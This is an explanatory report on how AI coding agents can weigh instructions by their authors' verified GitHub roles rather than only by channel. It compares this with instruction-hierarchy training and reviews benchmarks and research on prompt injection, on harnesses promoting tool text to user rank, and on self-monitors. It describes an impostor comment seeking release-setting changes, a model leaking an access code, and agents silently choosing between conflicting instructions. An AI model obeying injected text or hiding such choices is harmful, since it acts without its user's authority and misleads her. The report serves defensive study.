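# Using author roles and permissions to decide which instructions an AI agent obeys

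## Agents that read text by many authors

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look things up and make changes. Many agents now work in places where groups of people write, such as issue trackers, code reviews and group chats. Any of that text may contain instructions, and its author may not have the authority to give them. The platforms that host the text keep author metadata, which includes each author's account name, role, permissions, past activity and account age. An agent, or the software around it, can use this metadata to decide which instructions to obey.

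The best-documented case is GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss it. Each project is stored in a repository. People report bugs by opening an issue, a page with a comment thread. They propose changes through a pull request, which others can review before someone with the necessary rights merges it into the main code. A coding agent does parts of this work by itself. GitHub says its Copilot cloud agent creates branches (separate lines of work on the code), writes code and opens pull requests in response to issues people assign to it.

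### How a harness builds the model's input

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent's harness, the software around the model, does everything else: it assembles the model's input, runs tools and enforces rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

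The prompt is a list of items. Each item in the opening list has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, and the roles, from most weight to least, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex first adds a developer message that describes the sandbox (the restricted environment in which shell commands run) and says when to ask the user for permission. It then adds any instructions from the user's settings, a short note on the working folder, and finally the user's request.

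Tool output arrives later and in a different form. In Bolin's example, the model requests a project's README file, and the harness returns an item with three parts: a type, an identifier that links it to the call, and the output. The output contains the whole file as a single string. The item has no field for who wrote the file or each line. Other companies package tool output differently. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Context Gets Root* that Anthropic places tool results in marked blocks inside user messages, while Google has a separate type of item for them. In each case, the packaging identifies the channel through which the text arrived but not its author.

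For a README this hardly matters. For a conversation it matters a good deal.

### One thread, three commenters

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes a program's export function write some dates one day early. The user also asks the agent to follow the discussion in the issue thread, where three people have commented.

Mara is a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, and has write permission, which lets her change the repository's contents. She writes that the fix belongs in the date parser and that the export format must not change. Theo has had one contribution merged. He writes that he has traced the fault to a missing time zone, and that an existing test expects the wrong date, so the test should change too. The last comment comes from an account opened that morning. Its author claims to be Mara using a second account and asks for a change to the release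 settings as part of the same fix.

A developer reading this page in a browser would see the account names and the labels beside them. She would probably do as Mara says, check Theo's diagnosis, and ask Mara about the third comment before changing anything. The information available to the agent depends on how it receives the thread.

GitHub stores each discussion comment as a record with separate fields for the author, the author's association with the project, the last person to edit the comment, and the body. Its record of an issue comment also has an association field. Problems start when a tool converts these records into input for a model.

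An agent that runs GitHub's command-line program through a shell tool can receive comments by many people as one string, in the output of a single tool call. Debian's *comments.go* is a copy of the code that formats comments in version 2.46.0 of the program. For plain output, the code sorts the comments by date and leaves out any that someone has hidden. For each remaining comment, it writes the account name, the association, whether anyone has edited the comment, and the review status on separate lines. It then writes two hyphens, the body, and two more hyphens.

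The program takes the association line from GitHub's own field, not from anything the commenter typed, as Debian's *queries_comments.go* shows. But the model receives that line in the same stream of characters as the comments, and only ordinary punctuation separates GitHub's lines from a commenter's. Other tools may format the thread differently. Agents can also access issues and pull requests through GitHub's own tool server (2026), and some harnesses skip the tool call and paste the issue text into the prompt before the model starts.

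Microsoft (2026) describes that last arrangement as a common pattern across vendors. An event on GitHub starts a workflow, which puts text that any user may have written into the prompt and acts on the model's output, often with access to passwords and other secrets. This allows prompt injection, in which someone other than the agent's user puts instructions in material the agent reads, to try to make it act on them. Microsoft's researchers have observed attempts in public repositories. The third comment in the example would be one if Mara didn't write it. Theo's comment is harder to classify because he means well and may be right, but he too is telling the agent to do something that its user never mentioned.

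### Whose instructions count

A principal is a party whose instructions the agent should act on, such as its user or its operator (the person or company that deployed it). The user in the example is plainly a principal. It is less clear whether Mara is one. She did not start the agent and may not know it is running, but the user told the agent to follow the discussion, and Mara has influence on this project.

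The AI companies' published rules first rank instructions by the channel they arrive through. OpenAI's rulebook for its models, as He and colleagues summarise it, ranks root, system, developer and user instructions, and gives tool output no authority by default. Anthropic has a looser ranking for Claude, which it calls a principal hierarchy. Companies also train their models to follow such hierarchies, which help against the third comment. But on its own, a hierarchy of this kind ranks Mara, Theo and the stranger equally, because all three comments came from the same tool. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, most agents in practice give equal weight to every comment, issue and pull request description.

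To tell commenters apart, an agent needs evidence of who they are, and the source of that evidence matters more than its content. A verified role is one that the harness obtains from the platform's own records. A claimed role is one that somebody asserts in text or in a field that the author controls. "I am Mara" in the body of a comment is a claimed role, however plausible the rest of the comment sounds. The association that GitHub attaches to the real Mara's comment is a verified role if the harness reads it from GitHub's record.

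Once a tool has flattened the thread into text, the model can't independently check either GitHub's record of Mara's role or a comment's claim about it. Only the harness can verify her role, because only it can query GitHub and keep the answer separate from the comments. The harness also has to retain that answer afterwards. He and colleagues showed, on six coding-agent harnesses, that when one agent delegated a task to another, text from a tool could reappear as a user's message, and that the second agent then acted on it.

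### What GitHub records about an author

People often confuse two records GitHub keeps about a commenter. The permission determines what the person can do in the repository, and the author association is a label for how the person is related to it.

Permissions come in roles. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* ranks five of them, from least access to most:

- Read allows a person to view the project, comment, open issues, review pull requests and propose changes from a copy of the code.
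- Triage adds housekeeping, such as applying labels, closing other people's issues and hiding comments.
- Write adds the right to push changes to the code, merge pull requests, and edit or delete anyone's comments.
- Maintain adds some project settings and the right to push to protected branches, which are closed to ordinary writers.
- Admin adds control over everything else, including who has access and whether the repository continues to exist.

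For an agent that changes code, the important division is between the Triage and Write roles. People below Write can suggest changes to the main code but cannot make them. Anyone with Read can submit a review, but where a project requires approval before a merge, only people with Write or above can give it. Write also lets people edit others' comments. Theo could not alter Mara's comment, but someone with Write could, and the words under her name would then be partly someone else's. The command-line program prints that somebody edited the comment, but not who.

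GitHub attaches an author association label to each comment, so this label is the most convenient signal for a harness to use. It has eight possible values. The definitions here follow GitHub's reference for Enterprise Server, the edition that organisations run on their own machines.

| Value | What it means |
|---|---|
| OWNER | The author owns the repository |
| MEMBER | The author belongs to the organisation that owns the repository |
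| COLLABORATOR | The author has an invitation to collaborate on the repository |
| CONTRIBUTOR | The author has committed (saved a change) to the repository before |
| FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR | The author has not committed to this repository before |
| FIRST_TIMER | The author has not committed to anything on GitHub before |
| MANNEQUIN | The author is a placeholder for a user whom nobody has claimed |
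| NONE | The author has no association with the repository |

None of these definitions mentions write permission. It is safe enough to infer it from OWNER, but not from MEMBER or COLLABORATOR. An organisation sets a base permission of none, read, write or admin for all its members. Under "none", members can copy the organisation's public repositories, as anyone can, but get no further access unless someone grants it. In a large company, MEMBER may therefore cover both the engineer who runs releases and a colleague in another department who has never opened the code. An organisation can also give an outside collaborator any of the five roles, and a collaborator with the Read role cannot change the code.

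The CONTRIBUTOR label records past work, whether that was one corrected spelling mistake or ten years of commits. The lowest labels overlap, at least as GitHub describes them. A brand-new account has no association with the repository, has never committed to it, and has never committed anywhere, so three labels seem to fit.

In the example, Mara's comment is labeled MEMBER, Theo's CONTRIBUTOR and the new account's NONE. The new account's comment is doubtful because the real Mara's account has a different label. The labels don't show whether Mara can merge code, so the harness has to look up her permission separately.

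### Four places where author metadata can enter

A harness that has this information can use it at several points in a run, and they protect against different things.

It can control who may start the agent. Many coding agents wait for someone to mention them in a comment; Anthropic's documentation describes a Claude agent that responds to @claude. Without a trigger check, which tests whether the person starting a run has permission to start it, any commenter could start such an agent. GitHub announced one in *Copilot coding agent* (2025), saying that Copilot would respond only when someone with write access mentioned it explicitly. One of GitHub's reasons was that people wanted to leave notes on a pull request without Copilot treating them as commands. In the example, the user started the run, so a trigger check would pass, but the harness would need a second rule to cover the three comments.

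Such a rule could govern what the agent reads. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes the agent as ignoring comments from people without write permission. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, built a filter that removes items below a chosen integrity level before they reach the agent. An item's integrity level is a trust grade that depends on its author and on any endorsement by a maintainer. If the harness admits only text from people with write permission, the agent won't see the false Mara's comments, but it will also miss Theo's, which may contain the correct diagnosis.

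The harness can also pass every comment to the model, label each with its author's verified role, and tell the model how much weight to give each role. The model can then still read Theo's diagnosis, but this approach relies on it to apply the ranking consistently, even when a lower-ranked comment is more persuasive.

Finally, author metadata can limit which actions a text may authorise. The harness applies this limit after the model proposes an action, such as changing the release settings, and before the action is carried out. Some harnesses already use a second model at this point. This model, as He and colleagues describe it, reads the session history to infer what the user wanted and blocks risky actions that the user did not request. A harness with author metadata could also check whose comment prompted the proposal and whether that person could have made the change herself. Mara's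 permission to merge a fix to the parser doesn't by itself mean that her comment, which she addressed to other people, should count as permission for an agent to merge one.

The agent can test Theo's claim about the time zone by running the code, so it hardly matters who made it. Mara's comment that the export format must stay as it is can't be checked that way. It is a decision, and it binds the agent only if she has the authority to make it. The third comment, from a new account, relies on that same authority. If the agent ignores authorship, it has to treat both comments as decisions or neither. To tell them apart by author, it needs a record of who Mara is that the new account could not have written.

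## Instruction-hierarchy training and the cases it leaves undecided

Without special training, a model has little basis for prioritizing its user's request over a sentence in a file it has just opened, since both are text in the same input. AI companies therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the channels that messages arrive through and determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. This training stops many attacks, but in the example thread, messages from Mara, Theo and the new account all arrive through the same channel, so the hierarchy can't determine whose instructions take priority.

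### How a model learns the ranking

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the models of their day to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. They called a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the higher-ranked goal, as when a customer asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. An instruction is misaligned if it opposes that goal or is unrelated to it, as when the customer asks the bot to explain an equation from fluid dynamics. They said a model should follow aligned instructions, ignore misaligned ones, and refuse only when it cannot proceed otherwise.

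Aligned and misaligned instructions needed different training examples. For aligned instructions, the researchers had a model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained the target model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained the target model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

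Wallace and colleagues assumed that any instruction in a web page or tool result was misaligned, so tool output got only the second treatment. They trained an attacking model to plant instructions in search results that would mislead the base model, then trained the defending model to answer as though the planted text were absent. Treating every such instruction as misaligned is stricter than their own definition, under which a link inviting a basketball fan to click for the score counts as aligned. They listed this blanket rule as something to refine.

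The researchers tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Robustness improved by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% against kinds of attack absent from training, such as injections through tools other than a browser. Merely stating the ranking in a system message improved robustness much less. The trained model also refused more harmless requests in two tests that the researchers had designed to provoke that mistake.

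Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's more recent training. Their rule treats each instruction as a limit on which responses are acceptable. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and go down the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that overlap contains at least one response
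- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if it contains none

A lower role can therefore narrow the choice that the higher roles leave, but it can't widen it.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and the rewarded ones become more likely. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a low-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instruction might require the word "kiwi" or forbid the model to reveal a PIN. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, fills the slot. It drafts a message, tests it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it based on the grade, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the finished prompt several times and earns a reward for each answer that follows the high-ranking instruction. In some tasks, the request only looks forbidden, and a refusal earns no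 reward. When the researchers left those tasks out, the model's helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

These exercises are deliberately simple, so that a failure reflects bad ranking of instructions and not a hard task. Training on them still led to fairly general improvements. The average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 tests, and from 44% to 100% on an internal test of prompt injection. The model also got better at resisting text that posed as a system message. Human attackers, who could revise their attempts and earned a bounty for success, beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. But when the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate kept rising. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes one way such failures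 arise, in which the model internally gives more weight to a user's request than to the system instruction it contradicts.

None of these tasks resembles the problem in the thread. The grading program checks only whether the model followed the high-ranking instruction, so the model never has to choose between two people whose instructions arrive in the same low-ranking message type. It could get full marks without learning to prefer Mara's instructions to a stranger's. Adding levels hasn't helped so far, because the new ones go at the top. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has separate levels for the platform, the developer, the user's settings and the user's message, but puts all data and tool output on a single fifth level. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues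 (2026) object to giving everything in one message type equal privilege, and propose ranks that a harness could set while the agent runs.

### What the companies' rules say

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, has five levels of authority. Root rules come from the document itself, and no message can override them. System instructions come from OpenAI, developer instructions from whoever builds an application on the model, and user instructions from the person using it. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. Everything else, including tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages, has no authority, and the model must treat any instructions there as information.

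A user can, however, delegate authority to a document. She can do this explicitly, by telling the agent to follow a page on the company wiki, or implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to obey the project's README, relevant code comments and AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. The delegated authority can also be limited. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer lets a customer's stored preferences govern an assistant's style but nothing of substance. The assistant uses the sign-off the customer wants but refuses to give her free shipping.

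When tool output contains instructions, OpenAI wants the model to ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and tell the user plainly that it did. The model should also consider which tool returned the text and how much control the user probably has over it. It should trust an AGENTS.md file in the working folder more than a stray text file among the downloads, and it should not trust a random web page at all.

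This advice comes close to using author metadata, but it attaches trust to a tool or a file. Even if GitHub is a reputable tool, a single thread on it can contain comments from both a maintainer and an impostor.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it has an updated chain of command and a new subsection on context. The guidance on context extends to memories and material from tools, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the new edition with the earlier one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Both editions describe intended behaviour, which OpenAI's production models do not yet fully match.

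The ranking in Anthropic's constitution for Claude is "explicitly non-strict", as He and colleagues put it, so a higher rank doesn't settle every conflict by itself.

### Three comments at one rank

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, formalise the ranking of channels. They define a context as a chronological list of messages, each with a privilege level, which from highest to lowest is system, user, history or tool. What counts as instruction or data in a message depends on the context. In a given context, a message has an instruction component, which is the behaviour it calls for, and a data component, which is content the model uses without acting on it, and either component can be empty.

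Their example is an email that asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of her inbox, the email is only data. If she wants the agent to answer her emails, the same text carries an instruction to reply, which may conflict with a system rule against sharing project details with outsiders.

An instruction is active unless it conflicts with one from a strictly higher level. Conflict includes going beyond what higher-ranked principals authorised. This rule blocks the new account's request in the example thread, because a user who wants a date bug fixed hasn't authorised changes to the release settings.

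Instruction-hierarchy training is not enough when the commenters disagree about the bug itself. Suppose the new account had written that the export format should change after all, contradicting Mara. Both comments have the level "tool", and would keep it even if the harness split the tool result into separate messages. Neither outranks the other, so both are active by Kariyappa and Suh's definition, and no fix can satisfy both.

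The formula in *IH-Challenge* gives a different answer. No response satisfies both comments, so the overlap is empty and the formula drops all the tool's instructions, including Mara's. Guo and colleagues also included a tie-break in their prompt for a checking model, under which the later of two equally ranked instructions wins. By that rule, the agent should obey the new account because it commented last.

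Depending on the rule, the agent may have to obey both commenters, neither, or only the impostor. Each rule is a sensible way to rank channels, but a developer would look at the commenters' names.

### Failures when the ranks are clear

A model can also go wrong when nobody disputes the ranking. Kariyappa and Suh used models' written reasoning to find the first point of failure. A model may overlook a relevant instruction, notice the instructions but resolve the conflict wrongly, or reach the right decision and then write a response that violates it.

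One experiment inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a later user message that conflicted with it. The models were Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Longer conversations generally produced more failures. When the system instruction concerned requirements such as letter case or required words, Gemma and Qwen increasingly lost track of it as the conversation grew. In safety tests, when Qwen failed, it had mostly seen the relevant instructions but applied the ranking wrongly, while Claude's failures were mostly in the final response. In one safety test, a model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal an access code, then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode for the user, including the access code.

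A smaller experiment suggested a fix. The system message told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma obeyed the system message 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. But when the researchers asked it directly whether the user's request conflicted with a higher instruction, it was almost always right.

They therefore had models monitor themselves. An input monitor reads the conversation during the main run and restarts the run with a warning if it finds a conflict. An output monitor reads the draft response and sends it back for revision. The input monitor added 17% to the median response time, and the output monitor added 48%. The output monitor cut failures to follow system rules by 81% to 99% on Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

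Attackers who adapted to the defence did better. On GPT-5.3 the input monitor reduced their success by only 45%. Across the models, it had flagged nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so detecting the conflict was evidently easier than stopping the attack. This kind of monitor has a more basic limitation in the thread, because it checks for conflicts between ranks, and Mara and the new account have the same rank.

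### When the harness gets the rank wrong

Hierarchy training also depends on the harness to put text in the right channel. He et al. compare the level at which text first enters an agent with the level the harness gives it later. If the later level is higher, the text has gained authority that its source never had. This can happen through delegation to a second agent, or through a stored goal or scheduled task when the harness brings old tool text back as a user message. If the harness saves such text in a custom agent's configuration, the text can return at a level above ordinary user messages.

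Their results are good evidence that the training helps but should not be relied on alone. The researchers set 13 harmful objectives and first tried three known attack methods with the hostile text left at tool level. None of the methods achieved any objective on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. On Google's Gemini CLI, the weakest harness, the most successful method achieved seven. Once the harness relabelled the text as a user's message, the attacks achieved all 13 objectives on all six harnesses.

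Automatic permission review, which three of the harnesses offer, did not prevent this. In one case the reviewing model rated an action as high risk but approved it because the record appeared to show that the user had accepted the risk. The models behaved as trained, but the assumption that a role label shows where text came from did not hold.

The definition covers only text that rises above the level at which it entered, not text that entered at too high a level. This gap matters for issue threads. If a harness pastes an issue into an ordinary user message without marking it as quoted, a stranger's words start at the user's rank, and no escalation has occurred under the definition. OpenAI advises developers to put such material in blocks marked as untrusted, or at least in a structured format. Products also differ in how they rank AGENTS.md. Codex loads it at user level, while Kimi and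 OpenCode load it above ordinary user messages.

Author metadata can get lost in the same way. If a harness summarises the thread for a second agent and passes on only the words, it drops both Mara's verified role and the "tool" label.

### "Address the review comments"

For many tasks, a well-trained agent doesn't need to know who wrote what. If it treats all tool output as information and obeys only its user, it can treat a comment the same way whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote it. An agent that summarises the thread, for example, can report the new account's request without carrying it out.

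Suppose the user has opened a pull request and tells the agent to address the review comments. If the agent behaved as Wallace and colleagues trained their model to behave, it would ignore the instructions in the comments and fail to do what she asked. She has to give the comments some authority, much as the woman who wanted her email answered authorized the agent to act on a question in her inbox. But she gives that authority to "the review comments", which include everything the tool returns, even a stranger's review.

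The *Model Spec*'s advice on relevance and risk settles many of these cases. If a comment asks for a clearer variable name, the agent can make the change no matter who asked. If a comment on a date fix asks for new release settings, the agent can ignore it or check with the user.

The difficult comments are relevant and plausible, but the agent can't test them. For example, one reviewer wants the old export format kept and another wants it replaced. In another case, a reviewer asks the agent to delete a check on incoming data, saying that another system already performs it, but the agent has no access to that system.

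The agent could ask the user, and it should when a mistake would be serious. But she would probably answer by checking who wrote the comments, which the harness could have done without interrupting her.

A better defence of the slogan is that the user wants a pull request the project will accept, and the comments are evidence of what it will accept. On this view the agent obeys only the user. That seems correct, but it makes authorship part of the evidence. Mara's insistence on the old format is strong evidence because she has write permission and her approval can count towards a merge, while the same comment from an account opened that morning would be almost no evidence. So even if tool output has no authority of its own, the agent still needs to know who wrote it. A separate question is how much a comment like Mara's can authorise once the user has pointed the agent to it.

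### The two approaches compared

| | Hierarchy training | Author metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the rank | The AI company orders the channels, and the harness puts each text into one | The project gives people roles, the platform records them, and the harness applies a rule to them |
| When the rank becomes fixed | The order during training, the channel when the harness builds the input | When the harness looks up the role, so a later lookup can pick up a change |
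| How finely it divides sources | Usually three to five levels, with all tool output on one | By account, and so comment by comment |
| What an attacker must do | Get the model to break the ranking, or get the harness to move text to a higher channel | Gain a trusted account or role, get a trusted person to endorse the text, or get the harness to lose or misread the record |
| How it fails | The model obeys low-ranking text, ignores harmless text, or can't choose between authors in one channel | A trusted author is wrong or hostile, a useful outsider goes unheard, or a correct role sits on someone else's words |

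A trained model sometimes violates the instruction ranking it was trained to follow, and a determined attacker can keep trying until it does. A permission lookup gives the same answer on every attempt, as long as the harness enforces the result in code. If the harness only writes the role into the prompt, enforcement depends on the model, which will again fail occasionally.

Training applies even to text for which no platform keeps a useful record of the author, such as a web page or a downloaded file. It can also help where the record is accurate but misleading. If Mara pastes a stranger's error log into a comment, GitHub will list her as the author of the whole comment. A rule based on her role would give the log the same authority as her own words, whereas a model that has learned to treat quoted text as information might not.

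## Whether models follow author ranks written into the prompt

After looking up Mara's permission, the harness can write her rank beside her comment and add a rule for what the model should do when commenters disagree. The model then has a separate rank for each author, which the flattened thread lacked. Researchers have tested whether models act on ranks assigned this way, and how they respond when nobody assigns a rank but the text mentions a title, an expert or a boss. Models follow assigned ranks unreliably and are fairly easily swayed by claimed ones, though both findings have qualifications.

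### Tagging each instruction

Zhang and colleagues call their scheme the Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy, or ManyIH. They define an instruction as the smallest piece of text that influences the model's behaviour, so a single message can contain several. The harness gives each instruction I a privilege value v, and a function f turns the pair into tagged text, f(I, v). A rule M for resolving conflicts goes at the front. With n instructions, the model's input is

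x′ = M ∘ f(I₁, v₁) ∘ f(I₂, v₂) ∘ … ∘ f(Iₙ, vₙ)

where ∘ means that one piece of text follows another.

In the ordinal form, the tag holds the word "Privilege" and a number. Under rule M, the model should follow as many instructions as possible, choose the one with the lower number when two conflict, and choose the later one if their numbers are equal. In the scalar form, the tag holds a value z, and the instruction with the higher value takes priority. Only the order of the values matters, so an instruction with z = 90 overrides one with z = 89 as completely as it overrides one with z = 5.

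A harness could tag the example thread like this:

| Comment | What the harness verified | Ordinal tag | Scalar tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara: fix the date parser, keep the export format | Write permission | Privilege 1 | z = 90 |
| Theo: add the missing time zone, correct the test | One merged contribution, no write permission | Privilege 2 | z = 40 |
| New account: change the release settings | No association with the project | Privilege 3 | z = 5 |

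The scalar form is easier to extend. If somebody with the Triage role joins the discussion halfway through the run, the harness can give her z = 60 without changing the other tags. With ordinal tags, the harness would have to renumber Theo and the new account.

These tags resolve the conflict that fixed message roles could not. If the new account asks for a different export format, its instruction conflicts with Mara's, which has the lower number.

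The tags do much less to stop the request about the release settings. Neither Mara nor Theo mentions those settings, so the request conflicts with nothing else in the thread, and M tells the model to follow as many instructions as it can. Taken literally, that rule means the model should obey the lowest-ranked commenter on any subject that nobody else has raised. Zhang and colleagues keep the ordinary hierarchy between message types, which should stop the request because the user asked only for a bug fix. For the tags to stop it, the harness would need a further rule, for example that the model must treat anything below Privilege 2 as information rather than an instruction.

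Zhang and colleagues also leave open how a developer should choose the privilege values. They expect the harness to work them out from things like the sender's role, under rules the developer sets, and they don't want users to write the tags themselves.

### ManyIH-Bench

Zhang and colleagues built ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks, to test whether models can use such tags. In 427 of them, the model writes a short Python program under twelve style instructions, each with its own privilege level. In one task, the model must write a function that computes hexagonal numbers. The level 1 instruction requires an open-source licence notice, the level 2 instruction requires a different one, and the level 10 instruction forbids any notice. Other instructions conflict over quotation marks, type hints and the length of variable names. On average, a task contains 9.8 conflicting pairs, and the model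 should follow six of the twelve instructions.

The other 426 tasks come from the prompts of 46 real agents, to which the researchers added conflicting instructions at up to seven levels. In one task, a therapy agent gets an instruction at level 3 to share stories of its own breakups and another at level 1 never to share personal stories.

The researchers assigned the privileges at random so that the benchmark would cover any ranking a harness might set. As a result, the top-ranked instruction can be one that project maintainers would seldom give. In a task based on a coding agent's prompt, the top-ranked instruction is to leave at least two edge cases unfinished, and it overrides an instruction to solve the problem fully. A model could fail that task because it tends to avoid poor work, rather than because it misread a tag.

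A model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and on coding tasks the program must also work. The *ManyIH-Bench* project page from JHU CLSP, the Johns Hopkins language centre, gives the April 2026 results for ten models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 4.1%. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported scores above 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with only two ranks.

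A good model in these tests follows the tags most of the time, even though the 40% figure may suggest otherwise. Even GPT-5.4 got all the winning style instructions right in only 67.9% of the coding tasks, but that would be about 94% for each of the six instructions if its errors were independent. The rate on contested instructions is probably somewhat lower, because some winning instructions have no rival.

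The highest attainable score may also be below 100%. A human reviewer checked 100 of the tests that a language model had written for individual instructions and found 81 faithful, 11 unclear and 8 wrong. Zhang and colleagues infer that a score of at least about 80% is attainable. But the 81% applies to single tests, and an agent task contains 2.3 groups of conflicting instructions on average, so the highest attainable score on whole agent tasks could be lower.

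### What makes the tags harder to follow

Accuracy fell as the number of levels grew. The researchers made three versions of the coding tasks, with 6, 8 and 12 levels, and kept the number of winning instructions at six. Between the 6-level and 12-level versions, accuracy dropped by 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the 6-level version contained no conflicts, so a model could pass it without looking at the tags. The drop therefore reflects the added conflicts as well as the added levels, and it doesn't show how well a model would handle many commenters who mostly agree.

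The form of the tag affected accuracy even when the ranking stayed the same. Switching from ordinal to scalar tags lowered accuracy on the coding tasks by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it by 2.3 points for Sonnet 4.6, so neither form is better for every model. In another test, the researchers shifted each scalar value by at most 3 without changing the order. Average scores changed little, but for five of the six models at least 8% of tasks went from pass to fail or the reverse. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of those changes. But a developer who picks z = 90 for maintainers instead of z = 88 may get different behaviour on particular threads, even if the ranking is the same.

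Reasoning helped, but not in every case. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% at the high setting. The two Claude models did worse at the low setting than with no reasoning, then recovered at higher settings. With reasoning off, they worked through each conflict in the answer itself, but they stopped doing so at the low setting. Length alone didn't help, since the largest Qwen model wrote about seven times as much reasoning as GPT-5.4 and scored 20 points lower.

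Zhang and colleagues have since tested three newer models, on the coding tasks only. GPT-5.5 scored 53.9%, GPT-5.6-sol 52.5% and Claude Opus 5 50.4%, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.4 and 51.3% for Opus 4.6. All three newer models wrote working programs more than 91% of the time, so their difficulty was with following the tags. Two of them ran at a setting that makes output more random, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. Still, these scores don't suggest that models get better at following tags just by getting better at programming.

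The benchmark's scores measure how well models follow correct privilege tags when nobody is trying to deceive them. The tags are correct by definition, and the instructions that should lose are plain sentences containing no claim of higher rank and no argument against the rule. Both assumptions matter a great deal for an issue thread, where a commenter may try to deceive the model, like the third one in the example.

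### Fewer ranks, and ranks that belong to people

A thread seldom needs twelve levels. Two or three would cover most projects, and some experiments come closer to that.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 models with downloadable weights from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. One experiment tagged instructions with priorities from 1 to 6 and told the model that the lower number wins. The smallest Qwen 3 model followed this rule about 51% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B followed it 72.5% of the time without reasoning and 91.2% with reasoning, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 93.9% without reasoning. The results rule out the possibility that any of the models respects even two priority levels in 95% of usable replies.

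In the paper's other experiments, which set no priorities, the order of the instructions tended to decide which one the models followed. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, the first lost most of that advantage, and many of the models usually followed the later one. These instructions were in messages from the user, so the result may not carry over exactly to tool output. But it suggests that the order in which a tool prints a thread could influence whom the agent obeys. The GitHub command-line program prints old comments first, which would happen to favour Mara, while a tool that printed the newest comment first might favour the impostor.

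Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested the simplest possible rule, that one source always overrides another. The sources were saved notes about a user's preferences and a "skill", a file of standard procedures that a developer supplies. In a typical scenario, the notes and the skill name different servers for deploying an application. Pandey ran 52 scenarios on three open-weight models, with and without a statement that the skill takes absolute precedence. Even with the statement, the two stronger models went against the skill in 3% to 10% of runs. On conflicts about facts and procedures, the smallest model followed the skill less often with the statement than without it.

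The agents also rarely said that they had chosen between conflicting instructions. In 89% of all of Pandey's runs, the agent did not mention the contradiction. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict and found them in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. A user who asks an agent to address her reviewers' comments would probably get a finished change without being told that two reviewers had disagreed or that the agent had followed the wrong one.

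Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, gave each simulated user a job title and an authority level from 1 to 10. In one scenario, a chief executive tells the agent to stop developing a new model and announce the decision, while an engineer asks it to continue and post updates to a personal blog. The agent sees all the requests at once and lists which it accepts and which it refuses. The researchers tested 26 models and found that performance fell substantially when users' requests conflicted, and that even leading models often failed to prioritize consistently.

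This is the closest of these experiments to a group chat or an issue thread, but the correct answer depended on both the users' authority and the company's interests, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one the model misjudged. The interfaces had no separate role for each person, so the researchers had to put every request into one user message with the names written in. They tried three ways of writing the names, from "says" to explicit tags. A harness that labels commenters is limited to the same options.

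### Deference to ranks that nobody assigned

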